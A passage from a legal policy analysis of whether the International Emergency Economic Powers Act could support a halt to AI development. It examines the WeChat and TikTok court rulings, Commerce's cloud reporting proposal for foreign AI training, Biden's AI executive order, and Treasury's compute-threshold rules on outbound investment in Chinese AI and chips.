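The plaintiffs were WeChat users in the United States, where the app had 19 million regular users. Many spoke little English, and WeChat was often their only way to reach people in China, where the government blocks Facebook and WhatsApp. One plaintiff, Elaine Peng, ran a mental health charity for Chinese speakers largely through the app. She had tried to move her clients to other apps, but most did not know enough English to use them.

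Beeler based the injunction on the First Amendment. She found "serious questions" about whether the bans amounted to censorship. The government argued that the bans did not target what people said, but even a restriction of that kind may not burden substantially more speech than necessary. Beeler found "scant little evidence" that banning WeChat for everyone would address the security concerns, and she noted that the government could have barred it from official devices instead.

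Federal courts in the western states can grant an injunction to plaintiffs who raise serious questions but have not shown they are likely to win, if the plaintiffs would suffer much more without an injunction than the government would with one. Beeler applied this lower standard, so she did not decide that the bans were unconstitutional.

The users also argued that IEEPA's exception for personal communications protected them, but Beeler could not conclude from the record that they were likely to win on that point. They did not raise the exception for informational materials in the same way, and they expressly accepted the 2019 emergency as valid. Her ruling is therefore weak evidence about the limits of IEEPA.

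If the government took a popular chatbot offline, its users might bring a similar free-speech claim, but they would have more trouble showing they had no substitute. The claim would be harder still to apply to a training run, because nobody would be using the model yet.

### TikTok and the exceptions in IEEPA

TikTok and ByteDance sued in Washington. On September 27, hours before the app-store ban was due to start, Judge Carl Nichols blocked it in *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2020). He put off ruling on the other four bans because they were not due to start until November.

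Nichols relied on IEEPA's exceptions for personal communications and informational materials, which bar the president from regulating either one, even indirectly. The government said it was regulating only business deals, but Nichols replied that the purpose and effect of the bans were to reduce the number of American users to zero, which would at least indirectly regulate what they sent and watched. The government also argued that the exception for personal communications did not apply, because it excludes messages that transfer anything of value and TikTok profited from carrying its users' messages. Nichols wrote that this reasoning would leave even a letter unprotected, since the mail carrier benefits too.

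On October 30, in *Marland v. Trump* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, 2020), Judge Wendy Beetlestone blocked the whole TikTok list nationwide. The plaintiffs were three people who earned money from their TikTok videos, including one who made between $5,000 and $10,000 per video. Beetlestone relied only on the exception for informational materials, comparing TikTok's videos to the films, artworks and news feeds that Congress had named in the statute.

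The government cited a Treasury rule that leaves material unprotected if it is not fully created at the time of the transaction, and said that this described most TikTok videos. Following an earlier appeals ruling, Beetlestone read the rule as separating work made to order for one buyer from material for a wide audience, and TikTok's videos were plainly the latter. When the government warned that her approach would create an "IEEPA-free zone", she answered that Congress itself had created one. Jeydel and Egan (2021), in *An "IEEPA-Free Zone" for TikTok and other Chinese Mobile Applications?*, describe the zone as also covering personal communications, but Beetlestone did not decide that question.

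The U.S. Department of Commerce (2020) gave notice in November that it was complying with her injunction. But the government had appealed, so TikTok still wanted protection of its own. On December 7, in *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2020), Nichols blocked all five bans. He again relied on both exceptions and added a ground from the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires federal agencies to make reasoned decisions. In an internal memorandum, Commerce had treated a complete sale of TikTok as the only way to remove the risk, yet it scheduled the November bans to start even if the sale went through. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2020) had announced in September that it might lift the bans if the security concerns were resolved by then, but it made no such commitment in the list.

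The two judges disagreed about what it means to regulate "indirectly". Beetlestone considered an effect on informational materials enough if it was more than tangential. Nichols, in his December opinion, agreed with the government that the protected material had to be a target of the regulation. The government still lost, because Trump and Commerce had written that they wanted to stop the flow of data and propaganda. Nichols suggested that the government might be able to close The New York Times for smuggling drugs with its newspapers, but it could not cut off the paper's banks or ink suppliers to keep out Russian propaganda.

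A president who gave different reasons for the same ban might succeed under Nichols's approach, but careful wording would help much less under Beetlestone's.

### What judges would review

Both judges in the TikTok cases rejected the government's argument that Congress alone should oversee the use of IEEPA. Beetlestone, citing a 1982 appeals ruling, accepted that declaring or continuing an emergency may be a political question, but held that courts can check whether the measures taken stay within the statute. If a president declared AI a threat from abroad, a judge might be reluctant to question the declaration but could still ask whether any foreigner had an interest in an AI lab's property.

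A president could avoid one of Nichols's grounds by ordering a halt personally. The Administrative Procedure Act doesn't apply to the president, so a lab could not use it to challenge the order for ignoring an obvious alternative. But Beetlestone noted that courts can still stop officials from enforcing an order that exceeds the president's powers under a statute.

The cases also show how quickly courts can act when a shutdown would do lasting damage. TikTok had been gaining 424,000 American users a day, and Nichols found that it could not win back users it lost during even a brief ban. Beetlestone considered the creators' lost income irreparable because they could not recover damages from the government. A lab ordered to halt development would probably make both arguments, citing the customers it would lose to competitors. The government would respond that national security outweighs those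 losses. That argument failed in 2020 partly because the judges found the evidence about China in general much stronger than the evidence about the two apps.

### The 2024 statute and the sale of TikTok

No appeals court decided whether the three judges were right. In June 2021 President Joe Biden revoked both orders, and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Rescission of Identification of Prohibited Transactions With Respect to TikTok and WeChat* (2021) confirmed that both lists of prohibited transactions had ended.

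Congress then passed a law for the purpose, the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which Biden signed in April 2024. It bars app stores and hosting companies from supporting an app controlled by a foreign adversary. Commerce had listed both kinds of service in 2020. The act names TikTok and ByteDance and lets the president add certain other apps. It gave ByteDance 270 days to sell TikTok before the ban began, with one possible extension. IEEPA's exceptions did not apply because Congress had created a separate power.

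The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the act as it applied to TikTok on January 17, 2025, in *TikTok v. Garland*. The justices assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. They treated the act as content-neutral and used much the same test as Beeler had for WeChat, but reached the opposite result. They held that keeping the data of about 170 million American users from China was an important enough interest, and that the act was narrow enough because TikTok could continue operating under a new owner. Nichols had faulted Commerce for ignoring that alternative, which Congress wrote into the act.

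The ban began on January 19, and TikTok went offline in the United States for less than a day. Trump, who returned to office on January 20, told the Justice Department not to enforce the act and extended that instruction several times. Although Congress had passed the act and the Supreme Court had unanimously upheld it, a continued shutdown depended on the president's willingness to enforce it. In January 2026 ByteDance completed a deal to move the American app into a new joint venture. The software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investor MGX each took 15 percent. ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, just below the 20 percent stake that can count as foreign adversary control under the act.

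### How much this helps the case for an AI halt

Supporters of a broad reading of IEEPA can fairly say that no judge in these cases doubted that it covers American firms serving a foreign-owned product. The bans applied to app stores and hosting companies inside the United States, and they failed because of the content the apps carried. Lawfare similarly read Nichols's first ruling as a decision about the statute's wording, not a challenge to the government's security concerns.

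But the judges mostly assumed that reach, because the parties disputed other issues and ByteDance's ownership made the foreign interest obvious. The plaintiffs in *Marland* did argue that the TikTok bans fell outside the 2019 emergency and needed a new declaration, but Beetlestone left the question open. If a lab's only foreign connection was a minority investor or a supply of imported chips, a court would have to examine the foreign interest that these judges could take for granted.

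The TikTok litigation doesn't establish that every such ban needs a specific law, although opponents of a halt can point out that a TikTok ban survived in court only after Congress had passed one. The judges who ruled on IEEPA in 2020 found that Congress had expressly withheld power over certain kinds of communication. They did not hold that the president needed a new statute to ban a popular service. In *Garland*, the Supreme Court had no reason to consider IEEPA. Commerce's 2024 ban on Kaspersky's antivirus software took effect under the same 2019 emergency without its own statute, probably in part because people do not use antivirus software to talk to each other.

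The 2024 act would be a poor template for halting AI development. Congress was not bound by IEEPA's conditions when it wrote the act, yet the act covered only apps under a foreign adversary's control. An American-owned lab would fall outside it, however dangerous its AI model.

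## Making American cloud companies identify foreign customers who train AI

Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on January 19, 2021, his last full day in office. The order uses IEEPA to regulate American companies that rent out computing power, because he was worried about foreign hackers. Biden extended the scheme to AI in 2023, and Commerce then proposed a rule that would have required cloud companies to tell the government when a foreign customer trained a powerful model on their machines. The proposal is the closest that IEEPA rulemaking has come to AI training inside the United States, but Commerce does not appear to have finished the rule.

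### From hackers to AI training

The 2021 order covers "infrastructure as a service", which means renting out servers on which customers run their own software. Trump (2021), in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, argued that foreign hackers used American servers for their attacks, then moved to new ones and destroyed the evidence before investigators could get the records. He relied on an emergency over malicious cyber activity that had been in force since April 2015. When the White House renewed that emergency in March 2026, it echoed the wording of IEEPA's foreign-threat requirement.

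The order's legal basis depends mostly on the customer being foreign. A hacker abroad is a foreign threat, and the hacker's rental contract is at least arguably property in which a foreigner has an interest. Trump described the order as authority for "record-keeping obligations with respect to foreign transactions", though he also told the Commerce Department to write rules for cutting off some foreign users.

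Commerce had 180 days to propose rules, but it did not propose any in that time. It asked for public input in September 2021, received 21 comments, and then proposed nothing for more than two years.

On October 30, 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI safety. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to propose a rule requiring cloud companies to report any foreign person who used their servers to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. It also told the department to extend the identity checks to foreign resellers of American cloud services.

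Biden set a temporary threshold for these reports. A model counted if its training required more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (FLOP) and took place on a large computer cluster in one data center. The cluster had to have a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second and internal connections faster than 100 gigabits per second. At full speed, a cluster of that size would need about twelve days to reach 10²⁶ operations.

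### The duties in the proposed rule

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security published its proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, on January 29, 2024. It would have applied to any US person offering these cloud services, including American resellers but not the foreign subsidiaries of American companies. A lab that only sold access to a finished chatbot would probably not have been covered, because its customers could not run software they chose on its machines.

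Before opening an account, a cloud company would have had to find out whether the customer and its beneficial owners, meaning individuals who owned at least 25 percent of the customer or had substantial control over it, were US persons. For anyone foreign, the company would have had to collect a name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and internet addresses, and verify the person's identity. It would also have had to keep the records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it, and certify its procedures to Commerce every year.

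Companies would also have had to report AI training, within 15 days after a foreign customer made a deal that could result in a covered model, or after the company learned of such a deal. "Knowledge" included awareness of a high probability, so a company could not avoid reporting by choosing not to confirm a likely deal. The report would identify the customer and give the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, the type of chip, and the security around the model's weights. Commerce could exempt companies with good security practices from the identity checks, but not from these reports.

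Commerce's proposed rule defined the models by what they could do, such as finding software vulnerabilities or generating disinformation, rather than by a computing threshold. Commerce planned to publish the technical conditions separately so that it could update them as AI advanced. Biden's temporary threshold would have applied until it published them.

The reporting duty did not let Commerce stop a training run, and customers did not need permission to start one. After inspecting a cloud company, Commerce could recommend precautions against training dangerous foreign-owned models. It could also open a review under its supply-chain program if there was a link to a foreign adversary.

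The last set of powers did let Commerce order cloud companies to close or restrict the accounts of a foreign person with a pattern of using American servers for malicious cyber activity, or of reselling them to people who did. It could do the same to everyone in a country where a significant number of people behaved this way. Cloud companies would have had 180 days to comply, and an order would have lapsed after a year unless Commerce extended it.

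A country-wide cut-off is the part of the proposal that most resembles an AI halt. It could have ended a foreign lab's training run in a Virginia data center even if that lab had never hacked anyone. But only hacking could have triggered the cut-off, not a model's capabilities alone.

### How close the rule came to American labs

An American lab that rented servers for its own work would usually have been exempt, because none of these rules applied to an account if the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons.

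The cloud rule also defined "US person" broadly, to include anyone located in the United States. A Chinese engineer working in San Francisco would have counted as a US person, even though the same engineer might count as a link to a foreign adversary under the supply-chain rules. A lab would not have come under the cloud rule because it had foreign staff or small foreign investors.

If a Canadian living in Toronto owned 30 percent of an American lab, the lab's cloud company would have had to verify that person's identity. It is less clear whether the cloud company would also have had to report the lab's training runs. The reporting duty covered training "by, for, or on behalf of a foreign person", and a company organized in Delaware is not a foreign person. But the report had a space for the customer's foreign beneficial owner, so Commerce could have argued for a broader reading.

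Two of Commerce's examples come closer to an American developer's own work. In one, an American company agrees to train a modest model for a foreign client, discovers during training that the model will be more capable than planned, and must then report the run. In the other, the American company does the training on computers it keeps in someone else's building, and the company, rather than the building's owner, must report it.

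So Commerce claimed power under IEEPA over training that an American company carried out itself, potentially on American soil. Anyone arguing for a halt could cite this. But the power depended on the company having a foreign client, and the company only had to file a report. The rule would not have required a report if the company had trained the same model for itself.

### The separate duty on American developers

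The same section of Biden's Executive Order 14110 also covered American companies' own models. Companies developing the most powerful general-purpose models, or intending to, had to keep the government informed about their training plans, their protection of the weights and the results of their safety tests. The temporary threshold was again 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Anyone with a computing cluster above 10²⁰ operations per second had to report its location and capacity.

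Biden based these duties on the Defense Production Act, the Korean War law on industry and national defense. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the relevant provision was probably section 705, which lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The Department of Commerce was already demanding reports from developers by late January 2024, and it proposed a permanent rule that September.

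Biden's lawyers may have thought IEEPA covered only foreign customers. There is some evidence for this in the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which contains the order and Biden's accompanying letter to Congress. The letter reports only the foreign-customer provisions as uses of IEEPA, and the order gives Commerce IEEPA powers only for those provisions. The order's two reporting duties both concerned large training runs and had the same main threshold, but Biden put them under different laws depending on whether the customer was foreign.

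But there are more ordinary explanations. The Defense Production Act lets the government collect information from American companies without a declared emergency or a foreign interest in property. Commerce already used that power to survey defense-related industries, and had used it to survey the AI sector in 1994. The cyber emergency would also have been a poor fit. Biden wanted developers to test whether their models could help with biological weapons or copy themselves, and neither risk has to involve foreign hackers. To use IEEPA, he would probably have needed to declare a new emergency.

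Neither the order nor the letter discusses how far IEEPA extends. Government lawyers who can use an easier law have little reason to test a harder one, so the choice is only modest evidence of what the lawyers believed about IEEPA's reach. Still, it means this order is not a precedent for using IEEPA on an American developer with no foreign customer.

Even the easier law, the Defense Production Act, drew objections. Some critics argued that it was about production and could not support restrictions. The Institute for Law & AI considered that argument weak, but acknowledged that Biden's use of section 705 was unusually aggressive for peacetime. Commerce had mostly used the section for one-time surveys, while Biden's use of it required AI developers to report indefinitely. In 1992 President George H.W. Bush had said that even peacetime surveys under the section would "intrude inappropriately"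 into the lives of people who own and work in American businesses. An order to stop training would raise far more doubt than a duty to report information, whichever law the president cited.

### What survived Biden's order

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. That removed the basis for the developers' reports and for the AI part of the cloud proposal. The revocation did not affect his own 2021 order, which the White House still listed in March 2026 among the measures under the cyber emergency.

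Commerce therefore still has instructions to write rules on identity checks and cut-offs, but no specific instruction to collect reports on AI training. It could ask for a new order or argue that the record-keeping authority in the 2021 order is broad enough to cover them, but it seems to have done neither. The entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, listed the rule as unfinished based on a copy collected in March 2025, and there is no sign of a final version since.

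The delay has also kept Commerce from making cloud companies close accounts. Under the 2021 order, it cannot do so until 180 days after it issues final rules on identity checks, and nearly six years later it has apparently not issued them.

Feldgoise and Dohmen's *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, written on behalf of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, supported the identity checks but advised Commerce to hold off on requiring the AI reports until American allies had complementary rules. Other commenters had warned in 2021 that the threat of being cut off might drive foreign customers to foreign cloud companies. An AI halt would face a similar problem on a larger scale, since labs in other countries could keep developing AI.

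The administration has since preferred a lighter approach to frontier models. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, expands voluntary security oversight but does not require licensing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered using export law to restrict foreign cloud customers. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) explains that Commerce does not regard providing cloud computing as an export. A Chinese company that cannot legally import an advanced American chip may therefore be able to rent time on one in a data center. Representative Bill Huizenga argued for the bill in the Congressional Record's *Remote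 Access Security Act* (2026), saying that those who can't buy the technology shouldn't be able to rent it.

Biden had tried to limit such rentals in a January 2025 regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. The National Law Review's *Throwing Away Toaster* says this would leave no export control on the provision of cloud computing as such.

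The bill would let Commerce require licenses for "remote access", meaning a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location than the item. Commerce would first have to determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Michael Baumgartner, a cosponsor, told the House that the bill concerned people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. But the text that the House took up refers only to "a foreign person", so Commerce could also apply it to a company in France.

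After the House vote, the bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to Latham & Watkins. It was still pending on June 25, when the advocacy group FDD Action endorsed it in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026). It doesn't appear to have become law since.

The large House majority suggests that many members saw a gap in export law. It is weaker evidence of a gap in IEEPA, because Trump already claimed the power to cut foreign customers off from American servers in his 2021 order. Congress may simply want a permanent licensing system that doesn't depend on an emergency. The gap in export law may also be narrower than the bill's supporters think, because Commerce relied on existing export controls in June 2026 to cut foreign nationals off from two Anthropic models.

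Baumgartner's examples of dangerous uses included training AI systems "that evade human oversight", which is one of the main fears behind proposals for a halt. But the bill would address that danger only when the person using the chips was foreign and used them remotely. An American lab might need a license for British researchers in London to log in to a cluster in Texas, but it could continue the same training run without one by giving the work to its staff in Texas.

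## Restricting American investment in Chinese AI and chips

Since January 2, 2025, a Treasury Department rule issued under IEEPA has required Americans to report some investments in Chinese AI and chip companies and has banned others. Like Commerce's unfinished cloud proposal, the rule depends partly on how much computing went into an AI model. Crossing a computing threshold can make a deal illegal under Treasury's rule, while it would only have led to a report under the cloud proposal.

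### Executive Order 14105

Biden declared a new emergency in Executive Order 14105, which he signed on August 9, 2023. He found that "countries of concern" posed a threat by developing technology critical to their military, intelligence, surveillance and hacking capabilities. He also found that the threat came wholly or substantially from outside the United States, as IEEPA requires, and that some American investments could make it worse. The order covers semiconductors, quantum technology and AI. Its annex names only China, including Hong Kong and Macau, as a country of concern, but the president can change the list.

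Biden was worried about the help that American investors provide as well as their money. The preamble to the final rule, the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), explains that this help includes prestige, management advice, and introductions to skilled staff and other investors. China could use it to develop weapons or break codes sooner.

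The order left the details to Treasury, which proposed a rule in June 2024 and issued the final version that October as Part 850 of Title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

### Who must follow the rule, and which deals count

Part 850, the *Outbound Investment Security Rule (U.S. Treasury)* (2024), binds every US person. That means citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, organizations formed under American law (including their foreign branches), and anyone in the United States.

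The rule generally covers deals with Chinese companies that work on one of the listed technologies. Treasury treats a company as Chinese if it is incorporated or headquartered in China or has its main place of business there, or if the Chinese government, Chinese companies or Chinese citizens together hold at least half of it, wherever it is. Stakes held by Chinese citizens who are also US citizens or permanent residents do not count toward that half. A company outside China can also come under the rule if it has a stake in a covered Chinese business and depends on that business for more than half of its revenue, profit or spending.

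The rule covers several kinds of deal:

- buying shares, or debt that can later become shares;
- converting such debt into shares;
- making a loan that comes with a share of the profits or a right to appoint directors;
- buying or building operations in China that will work on a listed technology;
- entering a joint venture with a Chinese partner, anywhere in the world, to work on a listed technology;
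- joining a foreign investment fund that will probably invest in Chinese chip, quantum or AI companies, if the fund then makes a covered investment.

The rule mostly does not affect small investors. It exempts publicly traded shares, index funds and passive stakes of up to $2 million in a private fund, provided they carry no unusual control rights. People who work for a Chinese company can accept its stock as pay. Treasury can also exempt a deal it considers in the national interest.

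The U.S. Department of the Treasury does not approve deals in advance. Its July 2024 proposal ruled out case-by-case reviews and licenses, so investors have to work out for themselves whether a deal is legal. Treasury can hold them responsible for anything that a "reasonable and diligent inquiry" would have revealed, even if they made no inquiry.

An investor must notify Treasury within 30 days after completing a reportable deal. The notice gives the price, the size of the stake, the business reason for the deal, and what the Chinese company makes and for whom. An investor who learns only later that a deal was covered has 30 days from then to notify Treasury. Banned deals carry IEEPA's usual penalties, and Treasury can also force the investor to sell the stake.

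### Foreign subsidiaries and American executives abroad

An American firm cannot always avoid the rule by investing through a company in Singapore. If the Singapore company is only an intermediary, Treasury treats the deal as the American firm's own. If the Singapore company makes its own investments, the rule applies when the American firm controls it. Control means holding more than half of the votes or of the board's voting power, running the company as its general partner, or advising it if it is an investment fund.

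Treasury puts the legal duty on the American parent, which must report its subsidiary's reportable deals and take "all reasonable steps" to prevent any deal the rule would forbid an American to make. Those steps might include written agreements, staff training and audits.

The rule also covers Americans who work for foreign firms. A US person may not "knowingly direct" a foreign firm's deal that the rule would bar an American from making. This applies to directors, officers and other executives who use their authority to order or approve the deal. An American partner at a Singapore fund can comply by staying out of the decision, the paperwork and the negotiations, and the fund can still make the deal. The rule therefore uses IEEPA to regulate an American's work for a foreign employer, but only the part that helps a Chinese company.

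### The thresholds for AI and chips

An AI developer can come under the rule because of how much computing it used or because of what its model is for.

| | Americans must report the deal | Americans may not make the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Computing used in training | More than 10²³ FLOP | More than 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Computing, if the training data is mainly biological sequences | More than 10²³ FLOP | More than 10²⁴ FLOP |
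| Military, government intelligence or mass surveillance | The model is designed for such a use, among others | The model is designed only for such a use, or the developer intends it for one |
| Cybersecurity, digital forensics, testing computer defenses or controlling robots | The developer intends the model for one of these uses | No ban on this ground alone |

Several commenters had asked Treasury to set the main ban at 10²⁶ FLOP, the figure Biden had used for reports from American developers, and one noted that some widely available commercial models had already used 10²⁵. Treasury chose 10²⁵ because it would cover several Chinese models whose scale and ability had implications for national security. It chose 10²³ as the threshold for reporting investments after considering how many known Chinese models that number would cover. Treasury therefore set the thresholds partly to fit the Chinese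 industry, so they do not mark a level of computing that it considers dangerous everywhere.

A Chinese company that substantially changes someone else's model also counts as a developer. Treasury gave the example of removing a model's safeguards. But adapting a model purely for internal, non-commercial use usually doesn't count.

For chips, the ban covers investment in companies that make chip-design software or certain advanced manufacturing equipment, or that build large supercomputers. It also covers investment in companies that design chips as powerful as those under American export controls, manufacture processors at 16 or 14 nanometers or smaller, make advanced memory chips, or package chips with advanced techniques. Americans may invest in companies that design, manufacture or package other chips, but they must report those investments.

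Some Chinese companies are already on American government lists, such as the Commerce Department's Entity List of firms subject to special export licensing. Americans may not invest in a listed company that works on any of the technologies in the rule, even where they would otherwise only have to report the deal.

### A fund with $20 million to invest

Suppose an American venture capital fund wants to buy $20 million of new shares in a private AI lab in Shanghai. The lab trained its model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times the threshold for a ban, so the fund may not invest. If it invested anyway, the maximum civil penalty would be $40 million, twice the value of the deal.

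The fund then looks at a second Shanghai lab, which trained its model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP, five times the threshold for a notice and one twentieth of the threshold for a ban. The fund may invest if it files a notice within 30 days, unless the lab intends its model for military use or is on one of the government lists. If the fund buys debt that can become shares, it must check again before converting, and it may not convert if the lab has by then trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

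Finally, the fund considers investing in an American-owned lab in San Francisco. Part 850 does not forbid the investment or require a report, however much compute the lab used to train its models. The rule places no duties on the lab when it trains a model. Part 850 also does not cover a Chinese investor buying a small stake in the lab, although the government's reviews of foreign takeovers or its data rule's limits on investment agreements might apply.

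The rule can also stop Americans from investing in startups that Chinese citizens founded in the United States, as Treasury confirmed when a commenter raised the concern. If Chinese citizens without US citizenship or permanent residence own at least half of a San Francisco lab, an American fund has to treat it like a lab in Shanghai. The fund may not invest if the lab used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model, and it must report the investment if the lab used 5 × 10²³.

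This is the one case where Part 850 could make it harder for a company to train AI in the United States. Even then, the company could use its own revenue, take an ordinary bank loan or find investors who are not US persons. It could also remove the restriction by selling Americans enough shares to reduce its Chinese owners' stake to less than half, provided the deal met the rule's conditions for buying out Chinese owners. Otherwise, the restriction might last until those owners became permanent residents.

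The joint-venture provision comes closer to banning a training project. It would bar an American lab from forming a joint venture in Texas with a Chinese company to train a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, even though all of the work would take place in the United States. A president could cite this as a case of IEEPA preventing an American company from taking part in AI development at home. But the lab could legally train the same model in the same building without its Chinese partner.

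### Why Treasury believes IEEPA covers investments

Treasury's legal argument rests on IEEPA's two main conditions, a foreign threat and a foreign interest. For the threat, Treasury relied on Biden's finding about China. A foreign interest is easy to find when an American buys part of a Chinese company, and for this condition Treasury relied on IEEPA's main clause, writing that the president's authority under it was unambiguous.

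In 1968, President Johnson used the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 to limit American investment abroad, which is a precedent for restricting investment in Chinese AI and chips. Congress later narrowed the president's peacetime powers, but that does little to weaken the precedent, because sending money from California to Shanghai is not purely domestic business.

Biden restricted American investors because their conduct might make a foreign danger worse, and a president seeking to halt AI development could make the same claim about an American lab whose models China might steal or copy. This argument would help with the foreign-threat requirement but not with the foreign-interest requirement. Biden's rule also fits the danger more closely than a halt would. It ends an American's help to a Chinese company and leaves the investor's other business alone, while a halt would stop American research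 that might never reach China.

One commenter on the proposed rule argued that IEEPA could not support even the investment restrictions. The commenter reasoned that if the real concern was access to American expertise and professional contacts, Treasury was restricting the sharing of information, which IEEPA protects. Treasury answered that the rule applies only to investment deals, so it does not cover an American who merely gives a Chinese company advice or introductions. Treasury also included a section stating that the rule does not regulate, "directly or indirectly", anything IEEPA exempts.

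Treasury probably has the stronger argument, since buying shares is very different from exporting a book or a film. But in the TikTok case, Judge Nichols looked at what the government was trying to stop. Treasury had openly said that it wanted the investment restrictions to stop the flow of advice and contacts, so a court that followed Nichols would have to decide whether business advice counts as "informational materials". A lab might raise a similar objection to a halt if the government's stated purpose was to keep knowledge from spreading abroad.

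Another commenter cited *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, the 2024 decision in which the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. A court would therefore give little weight to Treasury's own view of its authority.

### The Harvard Law Review's criticism

*Executive Order Restricts U.S. Outbound Investment into Sensitive Technology Sectors in China*, a 2024 comment in the Harvard Law Review, argues that orders like Biden's depend on a "sweeping reading" of emergency statutes. Presidents have used IEEPA even in situations that seem usual and ordinary, and courts have mostly allowed it.

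The comment nevertheless ends by defending such orders, because Congress had tried and failed for years to restrict these investments. Lawmakers considered the idea in 2018 and put it in a 2021 bill, then dropped it from the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidized American chipmaking. In 2023 the Senate voted 91 to 6 to require reports of certain investments in China, but the final defense bill omitted the requirement. The comment argues that emergency powers are necessary while Congress is deadlocked and foreign dangers keep growing.

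That is a reason for a president to want the power, but it does not show that IEEPA grants it. The comment cites the legal scholar Josh Blackman's contrary view that "gridlock does not license the expansion of the Executive's power". If deadlock were enough, a president could order an AI halt whenever a bill like Sanders's got stuck in committee. The comment predates the Supreme Court's tariff ruling by two years, and the major questions doctrine gives judges reason to be more suspicious when a president does what Congress would not.

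### The COINS Act

Congress finally passed its own version, the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act), in December 2025 as part of the annual defense bill, which Trump signed on December 18. Baker McKenzie's *President Trump Signs COINS Act Codifying and Expanding Outbound Investment Regulations* (2026) notes that the defense bill passed with significant support and attributes the investment provisions to a bipartisan consensus.

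The act keeps Treasury's basic system of bans and reports. It adds supercomputing and hypersonic systems (very fast missiles and aircraft) to the three original fields, and lets Treasury add others that would aid a country of concern's military, surveillance or hacking capabilities. It also adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro to the countries of concern. Latham & Watkins' *Congress Enacts Changes to Outbound Investment Security Program* (2025) calls this largely symbolic, because sanctions already kept most American investors out of those countries.

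Investors will be able to ask Treasury confidentially whether a planned deal would be illegal, though its answer will not be binding. Treasury must also set up a public database of covered companies and a process for finding deals that investors failed to report. Congress authorized $150 million for each of the first two years. The act expires after seven years, in December 2032, and the program might then depend on IEEPA again.

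Congress gave the act two legal bases. The main program is now Title VIII of the Defense Production Act, the law Biden had used to get reports from American AI developers. Under Title VIII, the treasury secretary "may prohibit" a covered deal, so bans are at the secretary's discretion. Congress also gave Treasury 450 days to issue rules requiring investors to report any covered deal that Treasury has not banned.

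The other part rests on IEEPA. A separate subtitle, U.S. Congress' *Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security* (2025), lets the president use IEEPA powers to stop Americans from buying significant amounts of shares or debt in certain Chinese-linked foreign companies that knowingly do significant business in China's defense or surveillance industries. The subtitle does not cover AI developers as such, so an ordinary chatbot company in Shanghai would fall outside it.

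The difference affects the penalties. Someone who violates the IEEPA subtitle can go to prison. Under the main program, the act allows civil penalties as large as IEEPA's, but the law firm Latham & Watkins considers it unclear whether criminal penalties will still apply once Treasury replaces its rules.

Until then, Part 850 continues to apply under Biden's order and IEEPA. Treasury published seven more answers to common questions five days after Trump signed the act, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *New guidance on OISP's publicly traded securities exception and the COINS Act* (2026). HSF Kramer's *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026) reported in March that the old rule was still in force and that Treasury's guidance was to keep following it. The replacement must go through public comment before it becomes final. Treasury's deadline is March 13, 2027.

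The new rules could change the computing thresholds, because the act lets Treasury set the technical limits for each field. Chinese developers have trained larger models since 2024, so a ban at 10²⁵ FLOP probably covers more of them now than it did then.

### Did Congress approve of using IEEPA?

Lawyers can read the COINS Act as an endorsement of what Biden did. Congress kept his program's structure and did not suggest that he had exceeded his powers. It also said the act does not limit the president's existing authority, and it chose IEEPA for the sanctions subtitle. Blank Rome's *The COINS Act* says the law puts "Congress' imprint" on the program. Such signals can matter in court. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld presidential orders that suspended Americans' legal claims against Iran, partly because of the "general tenor" of Congress's legislation in that area.

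The act can also be read as a sign that a lasting program needed its own statute. Covington's *FY26 NDAA Outbound Investment Provisions Overview* (2025) describes a consensus for anchoring the restrictions in law "rather than in executive action alone". Congress created a separate power for the main program instead of simply confirming Biden's order or amending IEEPA to mention investments. Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* says that Congress codified only "certain aspects" of the old program.

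These readings are compatible, because lawmakers could believe that Biden had acted legally and still want rules that the next president could not cancel by order. The clause preserving the president's existing authority is weak evidence, since it does not define the limits of that authority. The IEEPA subtitle is better evidence, because it authorizes something very similar to Trump's 2020 executive order barring Americans from trading in the securities of Chinese military companies, and Congress did not treat that earlier ban as a mistake. On balance, Congress seems to have accepted IEEPA as a basis for keeping American money out of Chinese companies.

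That acceptance would do little to help a president halt AI development. Congress approved restrictions on specific dealings with people and companies tied to listed countries, and nothing in the act suggests that Congress thought American AI research was covered.

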